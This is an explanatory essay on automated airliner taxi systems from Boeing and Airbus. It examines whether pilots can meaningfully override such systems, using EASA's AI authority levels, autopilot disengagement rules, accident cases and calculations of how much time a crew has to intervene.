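# Whether pilots can override an automated taxi system, and what they remain responsible for while monitoring it

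## Automated taxiing and the role it gives the crew

Taxiing is an airliner's movement along the ground under its own power, between the gate and the runway, before take-off and after landing. Pilots still do it by hand. Boeing and Airbus have tested automated taxi systems, which plan a ground route and operate the thrust, steering and brakes to follow it while the two pilots (the flight crew) watch. Neither company has put such a system into airline service.

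Boeing worked out its automated taxiing design with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe. Under that design, pilots can override the system at any time and remain responsible for operating the aircraft safely. Holding them responsible seems reasonable if they can always take back control. In practice, that depends on the equipment, the time available and how people behave when their job is to monitor.

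### How crews taxi an airliner today

During taxiing, one pilot steers with a small hand control called a tiller, which turns the nosewheel, and uses foot pedals for braking and smaller corrections. At many airlines this is always the captain. The other pilot usually works the radio, follows the route on the airport chart and helps keep a lookout. According to the magazine Aerospace America, an autopilot can control a modern airliner from about five seconds after take-off. Between terminal and runway, however, the pilots must steer, following controllers' spoken instructions.

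Those instructions come as a clearance, which is permission to move along a stated route to a stated point. A ground controller might clear an aircraft to taxi to runway 27 via taxiways Alpha and Delta and to hold short of runway 33. A hold-short line is a marking before a runway or taxiway that an aircraft may not cross without clearance, so this aircraft would stop at the line before runway 33 until the controller lets it across. The pilot repeats the clearance over the radio, which is called the readback, and the controller listens for any difference. The readback catches instructions the crew misheard, but a pilot who repeats the route correctly can still take a wrong turn afterwards.

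Much of the difficulty of taxiing comes from the aircraft's size. The A350 that Airbus uses for its tests has a wingspan of 64.7 metres (FlightGlobal, 2025), so each wingtip is more than 32 metres to the side of the pilots. On many large aircraft, the pilots cannot see the wingtips from their seats. Pierre Bizet, a pilot and engineer at Airbus UpNext, Airbus's experimental technology subsidiary, told Aerospace America that taxiing software needs positions accurate to the centimetre, while accuracy to within metres is enough to avoid collisions in the air.

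Airports have also become harder to navigate. An aircraft could once make a simple turn from runway to terminal, but on today's layouts, Bizet said, "you could lose yourself". Jonathan Rigaud, who heads Airbus's automated taxiing project, told Min for *Airbus at Vivatech* (2026) that Paris Charles de Gaulle has more than 115 kilometres of taxiways. When a crew does not know its way, a controller can give progressive instructions, one turn at a time, but this leaves less radio time for everyone else on the frequency. Crews also have to taxi among other aircraft, tugs, buses and fuel trucks.

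### The system Boeing worked out with EASA

The two organisations are studying the system under an innovation partnership contract, which lets EASA try out its future rules on a real design before anyone applies for certification. Boeing describes two main parts: a perception subsystem, built on machine learning, that detects and classifies objects and ground markings, and a control subsystem that uses that information to operate the nosewheel, thrust and brakes "under pilot oversight". In March 2024 EASA published a fuller description as a worked example in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which sets out the requirements the agency expects to set for such systems. The example follows an arrival at Seattle-Tacoma International Airport.

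Once the aircraft has left the runway, ground control radios a clearance to the gate in ordinary speech. The system picks out the flight's call sign, checks that the message is valid and processes the route. It then transmits the readback without a pilot approving it first, and can request clarification from the controller. The crew listens in and can correct what the system has transmitted.

The system next locates the aircraft on its airport map, detects nearby obstacles and plans a route from the clearance the crew has confirmed. The crew checks the route on a display, amends it if necessary and activates the system. The pilots therefore have two chances to stop an error before the system starts to steer. They can catch a misinterpreted clearance when they are asked to confirm it, and checking the display lets them catch a bad route even if the clearance was interpreted correctly.

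From there the system sets the thrust, turns the nosewheel and brakes. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, finds obstacles in the aircraft's path, and the system stops, follows the obstacle or goes around it. Boeing planned to add cameras so that the system could identify the kind of object it had detected and better predict its movement. The aircraft's existing control systems carry out the system's commands as they would a pilot's. They also back-drive the pilots' controls, moving them along with the automation, so a pilot with a hand on the tiller should be able to feel a turn begin.

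Ground control may change the clearance while the aircraft is taxiing. The system then adjusts the route and reads the new clearance back. EASA's scenario includes no second confirmation by the crew, although the same document's division of duties requires the pilot to approve a route before the system executes it. It is unclear whether this requirement also applies to changes made during taxiing. If it does not, a crew that is only listening in could miss a change.

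Like a human pilot, the system stops at a hold-short line unless its clearance permits it to cross. This default is sensible because if the system misses a clearance, the aircraft stands still and the controller asks why. The dangerous error is registering a permission to cross that the controller never gave, or gave to another aircraft, which is partly why the system checks whom each message addresses. The system's task ends when it stops the aircraft at the gate. The procedure requires no equipment that a commercial airport does not already have.

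### From steering to monitoring

EASA's document includes a table of who is responsible for what, from air traffic control to the brakes. In it, pilots ensure the safe operation of the aircraft and hold ultimate authority over its movement. More specifically, they oversee the system and intervene or shut it off "if required". They change waypoints if needed, tell air traffic control their intentions, and ask the system for explanations so that they understand what it is about to do. They must also make sure that the navigation database uses current airport maps, keep up with official notices about closed taxiways and other temporary changes (NOTAMs), and decide whether the day's conditions suit automated taxiing.

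Most of these are tasks a pilot can complete. Ensuring safe operation, however, is a result that depends on everything on the system's list: receiving the clearance, planning the route, controlling the aircraft and avoiding obstacles. The table assigns obstacle detection and avoidance to the automation and gives pilots no matching task. Yet if the system missed a baggage cart, the crew would still have failed to ensure safe operation. Responsibility for the maps also overlaps, since the airline's operations staff must supply accurate and current ones and the pilots must make sure that the database is using them.

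EASA expects the usual two-person crew, with training needs and a division of work much like today's, except that the pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system instead. Monitoring means watching what the system and the aircraft do and comparing it with what they should do. A pilot who steers has to look outside and react continuously, or the aircraft leaves the centreline within seconds, whereas a pilot who monitors can stop comparing for a minute and almost always nothing will happen. This is a large change, and the assumption that training will stay roughly the same overlooks it.

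During development, Boeing's engineers asked a human performance expert and a representative of the pilots who would use the system about the crew's role, and turned their answers into design requirements. The table is an early result of a hazard analysis, and EASA describes it as preliminary and likely to change as the design matures. Even so, it is the most detailed public account of what a manufacturer and a regulator think a monitoring pilot should do on the ground.

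### What Boeing and Airbus have tested

Boeing's published tests are less advanced than that design. In 2025 the company taxied a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft, back and forth on a runway in California. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the demonstrations took place in May at NASA's Ames Research Center and connects them to the EASA partnership. Boeing (2025) tested two technologies together. "Digital taxi" combines data from aircraft, ground vehicles and airspace controls into a single set of taxi instructions, shown as text and maps. "Auto taxi" combines those instructions with sensor information and steers the aircraft.

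Engineers in a trailer beside the runway transcribed the controller's spoken instructions and sent them to the aircraft as data, to simulate an airport with digital air traffic control. On board, a test pilot, a flight test director and two engineers accepted each instruction, then either taxied by hand or switched on auto taxi. The airfield was quiet, so the team re-created normal airport traffic digitally.

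This was a reasonable first step in testing steering from digital instructions, and Boeing described it as one. But it left out two hard parts of the system in EASA's document, because people rather than software turned the controller's speech into instructions, and the busy airport was simulated. The tests also provide little evidence about monitoring. Four test specialists who expect problems and watch for them on an experimental run are a poor guide to how two airline pilots would behave on their five-hundredth uneventful taxi. Boeing said that tests on a commercial jetliner "may be planned in the future".

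EASA (2025) reported that the company presented its auto-taxi work at a conference in Cologne in August 2025. EASA had promised further details once the partnership ended and a report came out. As of December 2026, neither organisation appears to have published that report.

Airbus started earlier and has gone further with real aircraft. In June 2018 it launched a project called Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing to find out whether an aircraft could manage these phases by image recognition, without signals from ground equipment (Airbus, 2026). FlightGlobal reported at the time that Airbus had announced success in all three phases after two years and more than 500 flights. A second project, DragonFly, began in November 2020 and included work on reducing the crew's workload during taxi.

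Optimate, the programme that followed, focused on ground operations. Airbus (2024) describes its main tool, an electric truck with a replica A350 cockpit that can roll along a runway like an airliner. The truck carries lidar, cameras, satellite positioning and inertial sensors. Two pilots sit at Airbus controls, including a tiller and pedals, and a button switches the truck from road driving to aircraft simulation. UpNext tested it near Toulouse, then at Toulouse-Blagnac airport, where it simulated a departure from a gate and taxied automatically across the airfield in contact with the tower. The collision-avoidance software treated the truck as if it had an A350's wings.

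In 2025 the truck moved on to Charles de Gaulle, where it appeared on controllers' screens under the call sign OPTI-1. Its pilots pushed back from terminal gates and followed taxi instructions amid airline traffic. Aerospace America reported that Rigaud compared the software to cruise control, lane assist and automatic braking in a car. Airbus declined to share its first results with the magazine or explain how it would measure success. Rigaud did give FlightGlobal one finding, that GPS alone was not robust enough to fix an aircraft's position on the ground.

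It is less certain how far Optimate got with an actual airliner. Airbus (2024) had planned to demonstrate automated taxiing on an A350-1000 in the last quarter of 2024. FlightGlobal reported that ground tests of the A350 took place in March 2025, in real traffic and with the truck's software on board, but it is unclear whether the system itself steered. At about the same time, Aerospace America described the move to the A350 as still undecided. The programme was to finish with a fully automated gate-to-gate flight, first planned for early 2026. The flight would include a simulated diversion for bad weather, in which the crew would accept or reject the system's choice of airport. In June 2026, Airbus still described this flight as a future event.

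Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reported in October that the three-year programme had ended after 500 hours on the tarmac. Airbus does not seem to have published its own account of the ending, and there is no public confirmation that the gate-to-gate flight took place. The ending is not in itself a bad sign, because UpNext gives each of its demonstrators two to three years to deliver results, as Airbus' *Pioneering the future of flight* explains, and the company has always decided whether to build a product after the tests. There is no published figure for how often the pilots in the truck or the aircraft had to step in, which would be the most useful number for judging what monitoring demands of a crew.

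The two manufacturers agree on the division of authority. Rigaud insisted to Min that pilots would still make the decisions, with automation giving them better information. Boeing compares auto taxi to using the autopilot in flight, when pilots "constantly monitor" the aircraft and its surroundings.

### The case for automating

Boeing's case for automated taxiing begins with safety. In its account of the Caravan tests, the company wrote that ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of Boeing's own statistics for 1959 to 2015, 11% of fatal accidents happened during taxiing and other ground activities. The share of deaths could well be lower, because an accident on the ground may kill one worker while a crash may kill everyone on board. In the same statistics, cruise flight had 12%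 of the fatal accidents but 24% of the deaths. Boeing may have had newer data in mind, or may have used "fatalities" loosely to mean fatal accidents.

Whichever count is right, automated taxiing could prevent only some of these accidents, because ground operations include more than taxiing. In the first accident listed in Boeing's *2025 Statistical Summary*, a ground vehicle ran into a parked airliner in Munich, which no system for steering aircraft would have prevented. The net benefit would depend on the share of deaths in which a crew misunderstood a clearance, took a wrong turn or hit something it should have seen, and on how many deaths the automation caused in new accidents.

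Still, the mechanism Boeing has in mind is plausible. Controllers now give taxi instructions only by voice, and crews sometimes misunderstand them. A system that holds the clearance as data and displays the route lets pilots check their understanding against it. According to EASA's document, sensors could also make the crew more aware of its surroundings, and ground controllers would no longer need to talk equipped aircraft through the airport turn by turn. Nobody has yet measured these expected benefits in service.

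Airbus puts more emphasis on congestion. It projects that the world's fleet will double over the next two decades while airports grow more slowly, and a quarter of the largest airports already count as congested, according to Aerospace America. Rigaud says aircraft taxi for more than 20 minutes on average. Better routes would save fuel, as would starting the engines later when the crew knows how long the queue is. Many of these savings come from sharing traffic information, so a pilot who steers by hand could achieve them too.

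Both companies also argue that automated taxiing would reduce workload. Airbus wrote in 2024 that with fewer tasks to complete, crews could concentrate on critical decisions, and EASA's document lists lower workload as a benefit because one pilot would monitor instead of actively controlling the aircraft. This benefit is in tension with Boeing's promise of constant monitoring. If the pilot who used to steer watches the system and the taxiway without a break, that pilot has little attention for anything else. Turning to other tasks would lower the workload but also reduce the monitoring that the arrangement's safety partly depends on.

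### From the override to responsibility

To judge the arrangement it helps to separate some terms. An override is any crew action that replaces or stops what the system is doing, whether or not the system stays engaged; a press on the brake pedals might be one. To disconnect is to switch the system off, after which the crew must control the aircraft by hand. EASA's document promises both, "at any time". The reasoning that leads from this promise to the pilot's responsibility is seldom written out. In full it goes something like this:

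1. The crew has a working override.
2. There is time to use it.
3. The crew will notice that it needs to.
4. The crew, once it takes over, will do better than the system.

So the crew has control of the aircraft.

5. Whoever has control is responsible.

So the pilot remains responsible.

The promise in EASA's document covers premise 1 but not the next three, each of which can fail while the override works perfectly. If the nosewheel swings hard towards the grass, the aircraft may be on the grass before a pilot's foot reaches a pedal. If the aircraft turns onto a wrong taxiway that looks just like the right one, the crew may have ample time to intervene but no sign that they need to. A startled pilot who brakes hard halfway across a runway, with another aircraft about to land on it, may turn a small error into a collision. A *meaningful override* satisfies all four premises: it works, the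 crew can notice that it is needed, they can notice in time to use it, and using it leaves the aircraft safer.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up because all the premises must hold together. When a failure will harm the aircraft unless the crew acts, the crew can prevent the harm only if the override works, there is time to use it, the crew notices within that time, and its action then helps. If each condition had a 95% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were, a figure chosen only for illustration, the crew would prevent the harm in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of such cases and fail in nearly one in five.

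The sum also shows that how much control a crew has depends on the failure. The same two pilots may have full control over a system that drifts slowly off the centreline of an empty taxiway, and almost none over one that accelerates in a tight space between parked aircraft. Saying that the crew can override the system at any time leaves out this difference.

Premise 5 is a claim about law and fairness, so no test of pilots or aircraft could confirm it. "Responsible" can mean that the pilot has a duty to look after the aircraft, is legally answerable when something goes wrong, or deserves blame. In law, the duty falls chiefly on the pilot in command, who has final legal authority over the aircraft. Showing that a crew lacked control in some failure would remove this particular argument for holding the pilot responsible, but would not by itself free the pilot of responsibility. A legal system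 can impose duties and liabilities on people who could not have prevented the harm, although it is harder to justify blaming them.

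## What it takes to override the system

Pilots can override an automated taxi system in at least five ways, and what the aircraft does next depends on which they use. It may stay parked, come to a stop, or roll on with nobody steering. So the first premise, that the crew has a working override, may take more to satisfy than fitting a button and testing it, even though it looks like the easiest of the four.

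According to EASA, the crew can override and disconnect the Boeing system, but EASA doesn't specify which control does which. *Electric Taxi Auto-guidance And Control System* (Hughes, Nutaro and Haissig, 2013), a patent application from the avionics manufacturer Honeywell, is more detailed. It describes automatic guidance for an airliner that taxis on electric motors in its wheels instead of its jet engines. The design has a version of all five.

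### Five kinds of override

The mildest override is to refuse the route before the aircraft moves. In Boeing's scenario, the pilots do this by not activating the system, and the aircraft stays in place while they amend the route or prepare to taxi by hand. Usually this causes only a delay. The consequences could be worse just after landing, when an aircraft that waits too close to the runway may block the exit for the next arrival.

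The crew can also change the route during the taxi, for instance when the airline assigns a new gate. The system stays engaged, and the aircraft follows the old route until the new one takes effect. In the Honeywell design, a pilot opens a data page, enters the change and presses a button to activate it. If nobody presses it within a set period, such as two minutes, the system erases the draft. The system can also suggest a new route. If the crew rejects the suggestion, the aircraft continues along the existing route, so a crew that wants neither route must stop the aircraft or take over. EASA's document gives 30 knots as the maximum taxi speed, and at that speed an aircraft covers about 150 metres during ten seconds of typing, so changing the route is too slow to avoid a truck crossing ahead.

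Pressing a disconnect button switches the system off, but the effect on the aircraft depends on what the system was doing. On a straight taxiway at walking pace, little changes at first. In the middle of a turn, nobody is steering until a pilot takes the tiller. The aircraft heads for the outer edge of the curve if the nosewheel springs back to the centre, or keeps turning too long if the nosewheel stays where it was. If the system was braking for an obstacle, a disconnect that releases the brakes may let an airliner keep rolling or even gain speed, because jet engines produce some thrust even at idle.

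Boeing's back-driven controls should help when a pilot takes over the steering. Because the tiller moves with the automation, it is already at the right angle when the pilot takes hold of it, so the nosewheel does not jump to match.

A startled pilot may grab the tiller or stamp on the brakes instead of looking for a button. Designers have to decide whether such an input ends the automatic guidance, adds to it or does nothing. In the Honeywell design, moving the tiller ends the guidance, but Hughes and colleagues also write that the tiller is inoperative in automatic mode. Both statements can be true if the first movement of the tiller works as a switch and the tiller steers only after the automation has disengaged. How long the handover takes and where the nosewheel points in the meantime would then matter a good deal, but the application specifies neither.

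Touching the tiller ends the automatic guidance, whereas pressing the brake pedals during automatic braking stops the aircraft but apparently leaves the guidance engaged. Either design choice is reasonable alone, but a crew would have to remember the difference under stress. Ending the guidance at a touch of the tiller also means that a pilot who only wanted to move the aircraft a metre to the left loses automatic speed control as well.

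The guidance can also end on its own. Honeywell lists low tyre pressure, excessive speed and an excessive nosewheel angle among the triggers. A large nosewheel angle is most likely in a tight turn, when the aircraft most needs somebody to steer it.

Finally, the crew can command a stop and leave the system engaged. One press of Honeywell's Hold button halts the aircraft, and a second press lets it continue. The inventors expect pilots to use it when the tower tells them to hold, when they are waiting for clearance to cross a runway, or when they see an obstacle. This is probably the best of the five options for most failures on the ground, because an aircraft on a taxiway, unlike one in the air, can stop while the crew works out what is wrong. It would be a bad choice in the middle of an active runway. If the Hold button brakes through the taxi software, it may also fail along with that software,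 while brake pedals with their own connection to the brakes would still work.

### What the rules require of an autopilot

Regulators have already settled many of these questions for flight. The American rule is section 25.1329 of the federal regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduces in *Flight guidance system* (2022). EASA revised its specification, CS 25.1329, to correspond to it. Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot and the automatic thrust. The autopilot button must be on both control wheels (or their equivalent) and the automatic thrust button on the thrust levers, within reach of a pilot who is using those controls. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command.

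The rule also limits the "transient" that disengaging may cause, meaning a disturbance that neither the crew's inputs nor the surrounding conditions account for. Under normal conditions, it allows only a minor transient, which leaves safety margins largely intact and which the crew can easily handle. Under rare or abnormal conditions, it allows a significant transient, which might injure people, provided that recovery does not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. After the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning distinct from every other warning on the flight deck.

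A pilot may also push or pull against an autopilot that is still engaged, and under the rule this must not create a potential hazard. In 1994 the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was landing at Nagoya when the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning the approach. The pilots pushed the nose down to continue the landing, while the autopilot adjusted the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose up. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 people died. The FAA had the rule reviewed partly because interactions between pilot and autopilot could leave an aircraft hazardously out of trim (Federal Register, 1999).

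Under the FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies significant force to the controls, but not when somebody bumps the control column while getting out of the seat. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of American regulators and aviation companies, also includes disconnection by force in its safety measure *SE032*. The measure cautions against the autopilot's internal checks switching it off while it is properly correcting a deviation.

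The American rule for large helicopters, in the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2024), more explicitly requires both methods. One pilot must be able to overpower the autopilot, and each pilot must be able to disengage it. If the disengage button fails, a pilot can still overpower the autopilot.

### What carries over to the ground

An automated taxi system does not fit the wording of section 25.1329, which limits how much a system may disturb the "flight path" and refers to conditions of flight. Regulators can write special conditions for equipment that the existing rules did not anticipate, and they would probably start from section 25.1329. Some of its requirements would transfer easily, such as a loud and distinctive warning that the system has disengaged. That warning is at least as useful on a taxiway as in the air, because an aircraft turning on the ground will not hold its path for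 a while without a pilot, as a trimmed aircraft in flight will.

A disengagement button on the control wheel may be in the wrong place, because a taxiing pilot's hand is on or near the tiller. Some airliners have a tiller only on the captain's side. The first officer can then steer only with the pedals, which turn the nosewheel by a few degrees, and could disconnect the system in a sharp turn but be unable to complete it. Providing an override "for each pilot" would therefore require more than a second button.

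Regulators would also have to redefine a minor transient. A sideways lurch of three metres is minor at cruising altitude, but on a taxiway, where the outer wheels of a large airliner may run only a few metres from the edge, it could put the wheels on the grass or a wingtip into a parked aircraft. The acceptable disturbance would therefore depend on the clearance around the aircraft, which varies between taxiways.

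The requirement that an override must not create a hazard also applies to taxiing, where the hazard comes from thrust rather than from the stabiliser moving the wrong way. If a pilot brakes while the system is still engaged, the system may add thrust to maintain its target speed. The aircraft then surges forward when the pilot eases off the brakes. A designer can prevent this by making the system cut thrust whenever a pilot brakes.

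An American rule, Section 25.735, already covers the automatic brakes that slow an airliner after landing. Pilots must be able to arm and disarm them, and to override them by braking manually. This gives regulators a precedent for an automated taxi system's brakes, but not for its steering.

Under the autopilot rule, an autopilot must not cause hazardous loads or deviations even when it malfunctions, but manufacturers may assume that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". This assumption is the part of the rule that applies least well to taxiing, because the pilot could have very little time to react near obstacles.

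### Who holds authority under EASA's AI levels

The override also helps determine where a system falls on EASA's scale of AI levels. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and it sorts the higher levels by how much authority the human keeps.

| EASA AI level | What the system does | Human authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out predefined tasks; the human can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
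| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions fairly independently and shares out tasks with the human as conditions change; the human can still intervene in every action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the human can overrule selected decisions and actions for safety, after an alert | Limited | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | None given |

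The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for the pilot's responsibility. At Level 2, EASA requires that the human be able to intervene in every decision or action, and holds the human accountable for the operation, as now. At Level 3, the human can no longer intervene in every decision or action, and EASA accepts that it will have to reconsider who is accountable. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 in June. The rules themselves are still a proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

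A system's level is fixed by the most that the system can do in its dealings with the human, so a taxi system cannot be 2A on the taxiway and 2B on the radio. The level classifies the design but does not guarantee that the crew can exercise its authority in practice. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asked for a workable human role that includes alerting, override and recovery.

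### The readback exception

Boeing classifies its system as Level 2A. Pilots can override it at any point except when it reads a clearance back to ground control, which it does without waiting for their approval. They can correct the readback only after the controller has heard it. Boeing acknowledges that this exception leaves the pilots with only partial authority, which fits the description of Level 2B.

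Boeing still claims Level 2A for two reasons. First, the system performs a predefined task towards the crew's goal of taxiing safely to a destination, and it does not renegotiate the division of work along the way, whereas a 2B system would. Second, Boeing argues that a system should get the level it most closely resembles, even if it has one or a few features of a higher level.

The second reason conflicts with instructions EASA gives earlier in the same document. Under those instructions, a system that meets several levels gets the highest of them, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. On a strict reading, the partial authority that Boeing concedes would make the system 2B.

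The same instructions contain a better argument for Boeing's position. EASA warns applicants not to split a system into small functions, because this can produce too high a level, and the readback is a small part of taxiing to a gate. EASA's description of Level 2B also combines some authority over decisions, a shared awareness of the situation, and the ability to reassign tasks in real time. Boeing's system seems to have only part of the first. Either classification could therefore be reasonable, and Boeing expects applicants and the regulator to settle such questions case by case. The level matters because it helps determine which of EASA's requirements a system has to meet.

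The exception's effect on safety depends on the error. Suppose the controller tells the aircraft to hold short of runway 33, and the system reads back a clearance to cross it. If the aircraft has not started to taxi, this is fairly harmless, because the controller and both pilots can hear the mistake and the crew still has to confirm the clearance and check the route before the aircraft moves. Pilots are in much the same position today, since a captain who hears the first officer read back the wrong runway can only correct it afterwards.

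The error is more serious if the system confuses two similar call signs and answers a clearance meant for another aircraft. The controller hears the expected words, may not notice that they came from the wrong aircraft, and may then direct other traffic on the assumption that the right one is about to move. The pilots can keep their own aircraft still, but this does not undo any instructions the controller has already given. To correct the mistake, they have to radio the controller, which requires a gap on a busy frequency.

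The crew is least protected when the clearance changes during taxiing, because the pilots may not get to confirm the new one. If the system misheard it, the system could read back the wrong clearance and start following it at nearly the same time. One pilot would have to stop the aircraft while the other corrected the readback.

As it stands, the pilots can override the aircraft's movements "at any time", but they can only correct its radio transmissions after they are sent. Boeing could close most of this gap by having the crew confirm each clearance, and any later change, before the system transmits the readback. This would give the pilots a veto but cause a short delay on the radio. Digital clearances, which the people on board accepted one by one in Boeing's Caravan tests, would make this easier. EASA's division of duties lists the automatic readback as a future capability, so there should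 be time to change the design.

### When the controls do not respond

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying by hand. About two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but at first this seemed to have no effect. Then the aircraft responded, and he brought it back to its cruising altitude. It had pitched down to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 650 feet. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

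The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth* (2011). One of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false spikes in several measurements, including the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight control computers had a filter for such spikes, but it did not work when two occurred 1.2 seconds apart. The computers used the false angle and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although no stall was imminent.

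Disconnecting the autopilot could not have helped, because it was already off. The fault was in the computers and sensors between the captain's sidestick and the control surfaces, which are used whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying. Commands from Boeing's taxi system would likewise pass through the same control systems as a pilot's. If those systems were faulty, disconnecting the taxi system would stop its commands, but the pilot's own steering might still not work properly.

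This case supports only a limited conclusion. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this design flaw had pitched an A330 or A340 down, and the captain regained control within seconds. Most failures of a taxi system would probably be in its newer parts, such as the perception software, where disconnecting does help. But the case does show that testing the disconnect button is not enough to establish the first premise. Engineers also need to check which faults could block or delay a pilot's command after the system is off, and whether the brakes have an independent way to stop the aircraft.

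### When the machine brakes against the pilot

The computers on Flight 72 were designed to overrule a pilot who was about to stall the aircraft. A taxi system with automatic collision braking would similarly be able to overrule a pilot on the ground. Airbus' *Meet Optimate* (2024) lists "automated trajectory protection" as an aim of the company's taxi research. According to Aerospace America, the software is meant to keep aircraft from driving off taxiways or crossing runways with oncoming traffic. Airbus has not said publicly whether a pilot could cancel such an intervention.

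Honeywell's design lets pilots cancel an automatic stop. The system first warns the crew of an impending collision, and if they do not steer, brake or press Hold in time, it can stop the aircraft itself. A button marked "Auto Avoid Override" then lights up, and pressing it cancels the stop. The crew can leave collision avoidance switched off, but then they rely entirely on their own eyes. If the aircraft has a data link to the tower, a controller can also override the system by stopping the aircraft remotely.

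Letting the system brake first makes sense because it steps in when the crew has not reacted, and its sensors may cover a wingtip that the pilots cannot see. An unnecessary stop on an empty taxiway does little harm, although hard braking could injure cabin crew who are standing. On a runway with another aircraft about to land, stopping for an obstacle that does not exist could be disastrous, so the crew must be able to get moving again immediately.

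But a cancel button that works as designed can still lead to a collision if the captain presses it in the mistaken belief that the wing will clear a parked aircraft. It would be sensible to let either the pilots or the system stop the aircraft, and to require a deliberate action from the crew before it moves again. Near a runway, the system would need more cautious rules about when to brake, because stopping there is not the safe default.

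If the crew could not cancel the braking, the system would fail EASA's condition for Level 2, that the human can intervene in every decision or action. However, the scale might not cover the system, because EASA applies it only to systems that contain machine learning. A collision brake built from conventional software could take the same authority away from the pilots without having an AI level.

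## How many seconds the crew has

An override helps only if the crew uses it in time. A pilot must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot. The aircraft then takes a moment to respond, because brake pressure has to build or the nosewheel has to turn. All four steps must fit into the intervention time, which runs from the first sign of the failure to the last moment at which crew action can still prevent harm.

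In its draft requirements, EASA asks applicants to warn users of unsafe operating conditions so that they can act "in a timely manner". This objective does not specify a time. Simple physics gives a rough estimate of how long the crew has in two failures, one where the aircraft does not stop at a hold-short line and one where it drifts towards the edge of a taxiway. Both calculations assume that brakes and steering respond at once, so any lag reduces the crew's time.

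### A missed hold-short line

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards the line before runway 33 without a clearance to cross. The system should stop the aircraft there, but a fault prevents it from braking. Until the point where braking should have started, the faulty system behaves exactly like a working one, so the first sign of trouble is that the aircraft doesn't slow down.

An aircraft that moves at speed v and slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a is the rate of normal braking and b the rate of hard braking, the system should start to brake v²/(2a) before the line, and the last chance to stop by braking hard comes v²/(2b) before it. The aircraft covers the distance between these two points at its full speed v. Dividing that distance by v gives the intervention time:

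(v/2)(1/a − 1/b)

With illustrative values of 1 m/s² for normal braking and 3 m/s² for hard braking, this gives:

| Taxi speed | Normal braking starts | Hard braking must start | Intervention time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 13 m before the line | 4 m before the line | 1.7 s |
| 15 knots | 30 m | 10 m | 2.6 s |
| 30 knots | 119 m | 40 m | 5.1 s |

The crew has the least time to react when the aircraft is moving slowest. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft at 10 knots can start braking very late, and the crew can't notice a failure to brake until then. Most aircraft approach a hold-short line slowly, so these short times are probably typical.

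This does not make fast taxiing safer. If the crew learned of the fault at a fixed distance from the line, say 100 metres, slower taxiing would give them more time. They would have more than 18 seconds at 10 knots and about 4 seconds at 30. One inexpensive improvement would be a display that shows well in advance whether the system is set to stop at the next line. The crew could compare this with the clearance instead of waiting to see whether the aircraft brakes. At 10 knots, such a display could add far more time than any training in quick reactions.

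The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. On a wet surface where hard braking achieves only 1.5 m/s², each time in the table falls by half. The formula also assumes that everyone knows exactly where the aircraft is. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, require their taxi system to identify a hold-short line and stop at a safe distance from it. They point out that the software can act only on its estimate of the aircraft's position, while safety depends on the true position. At 10 knots, if the aircraft is 5 metres further forward than its software estimates, the crew loses about one of its 1.7 seconds.

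However, a crew whose aircraft rolls over the line would still have time to prevent a collision. Under Annex 14, the airport design standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the line before a large instrument runway is typically about 90 metres from the runway's centreline. An aircraft that crosses it at 10 knots needs about 13 more seconds to reach the edge of the runway. The crew would still have caused a runway incursion, which is a serious event in itself.

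### Drifting off the taxiway

In the second failure, the aircraft points slightly away from the centreline and keeps going. If it moves at speed v with a heading error of θ, it drifts sideways at v sin θ. If its outer wheels start m metres from the edge of the pavement, they reach it after m/(v sin θ) seconds.

With 4 metres of clearance between the outer main wheels and the taxiway edge, the crew has 8.9 seconds at 10 knots with a heading error of 5 degrees, but only 2.2 seconds at 20 knots with an error of 10 degrees. Annex 14 requires at least 4 metres when the cockpit is over the centreline, for aircraft whose outer main wheels are between 9 and 15 metres apart, such as the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A350. For aircraft with narrower landing gear, such as the Boeing 737, the minimum on straight sections is 3 metres, which cuts the times to 6.7 and 1.7 seconds. Many taxiways are wider than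 the minimum.

These times overstate how long the crew has to act, because they run until the wheels reach the edge, when it is too late. A pilot who only brakes needs room to stop, which takes v/(2b) off the time available. That leaves about 8 seconds in the slow drift but half a second in the fast one. Steering back is better in the fast drift. A gentle turn, with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², uses about 1.6 of the 4 metres and leaves the pilot 1.3 seconds to begin it. So the instinct to brake hard, which is right for a missed hold-short line, could be the wrong response to a fast drift.

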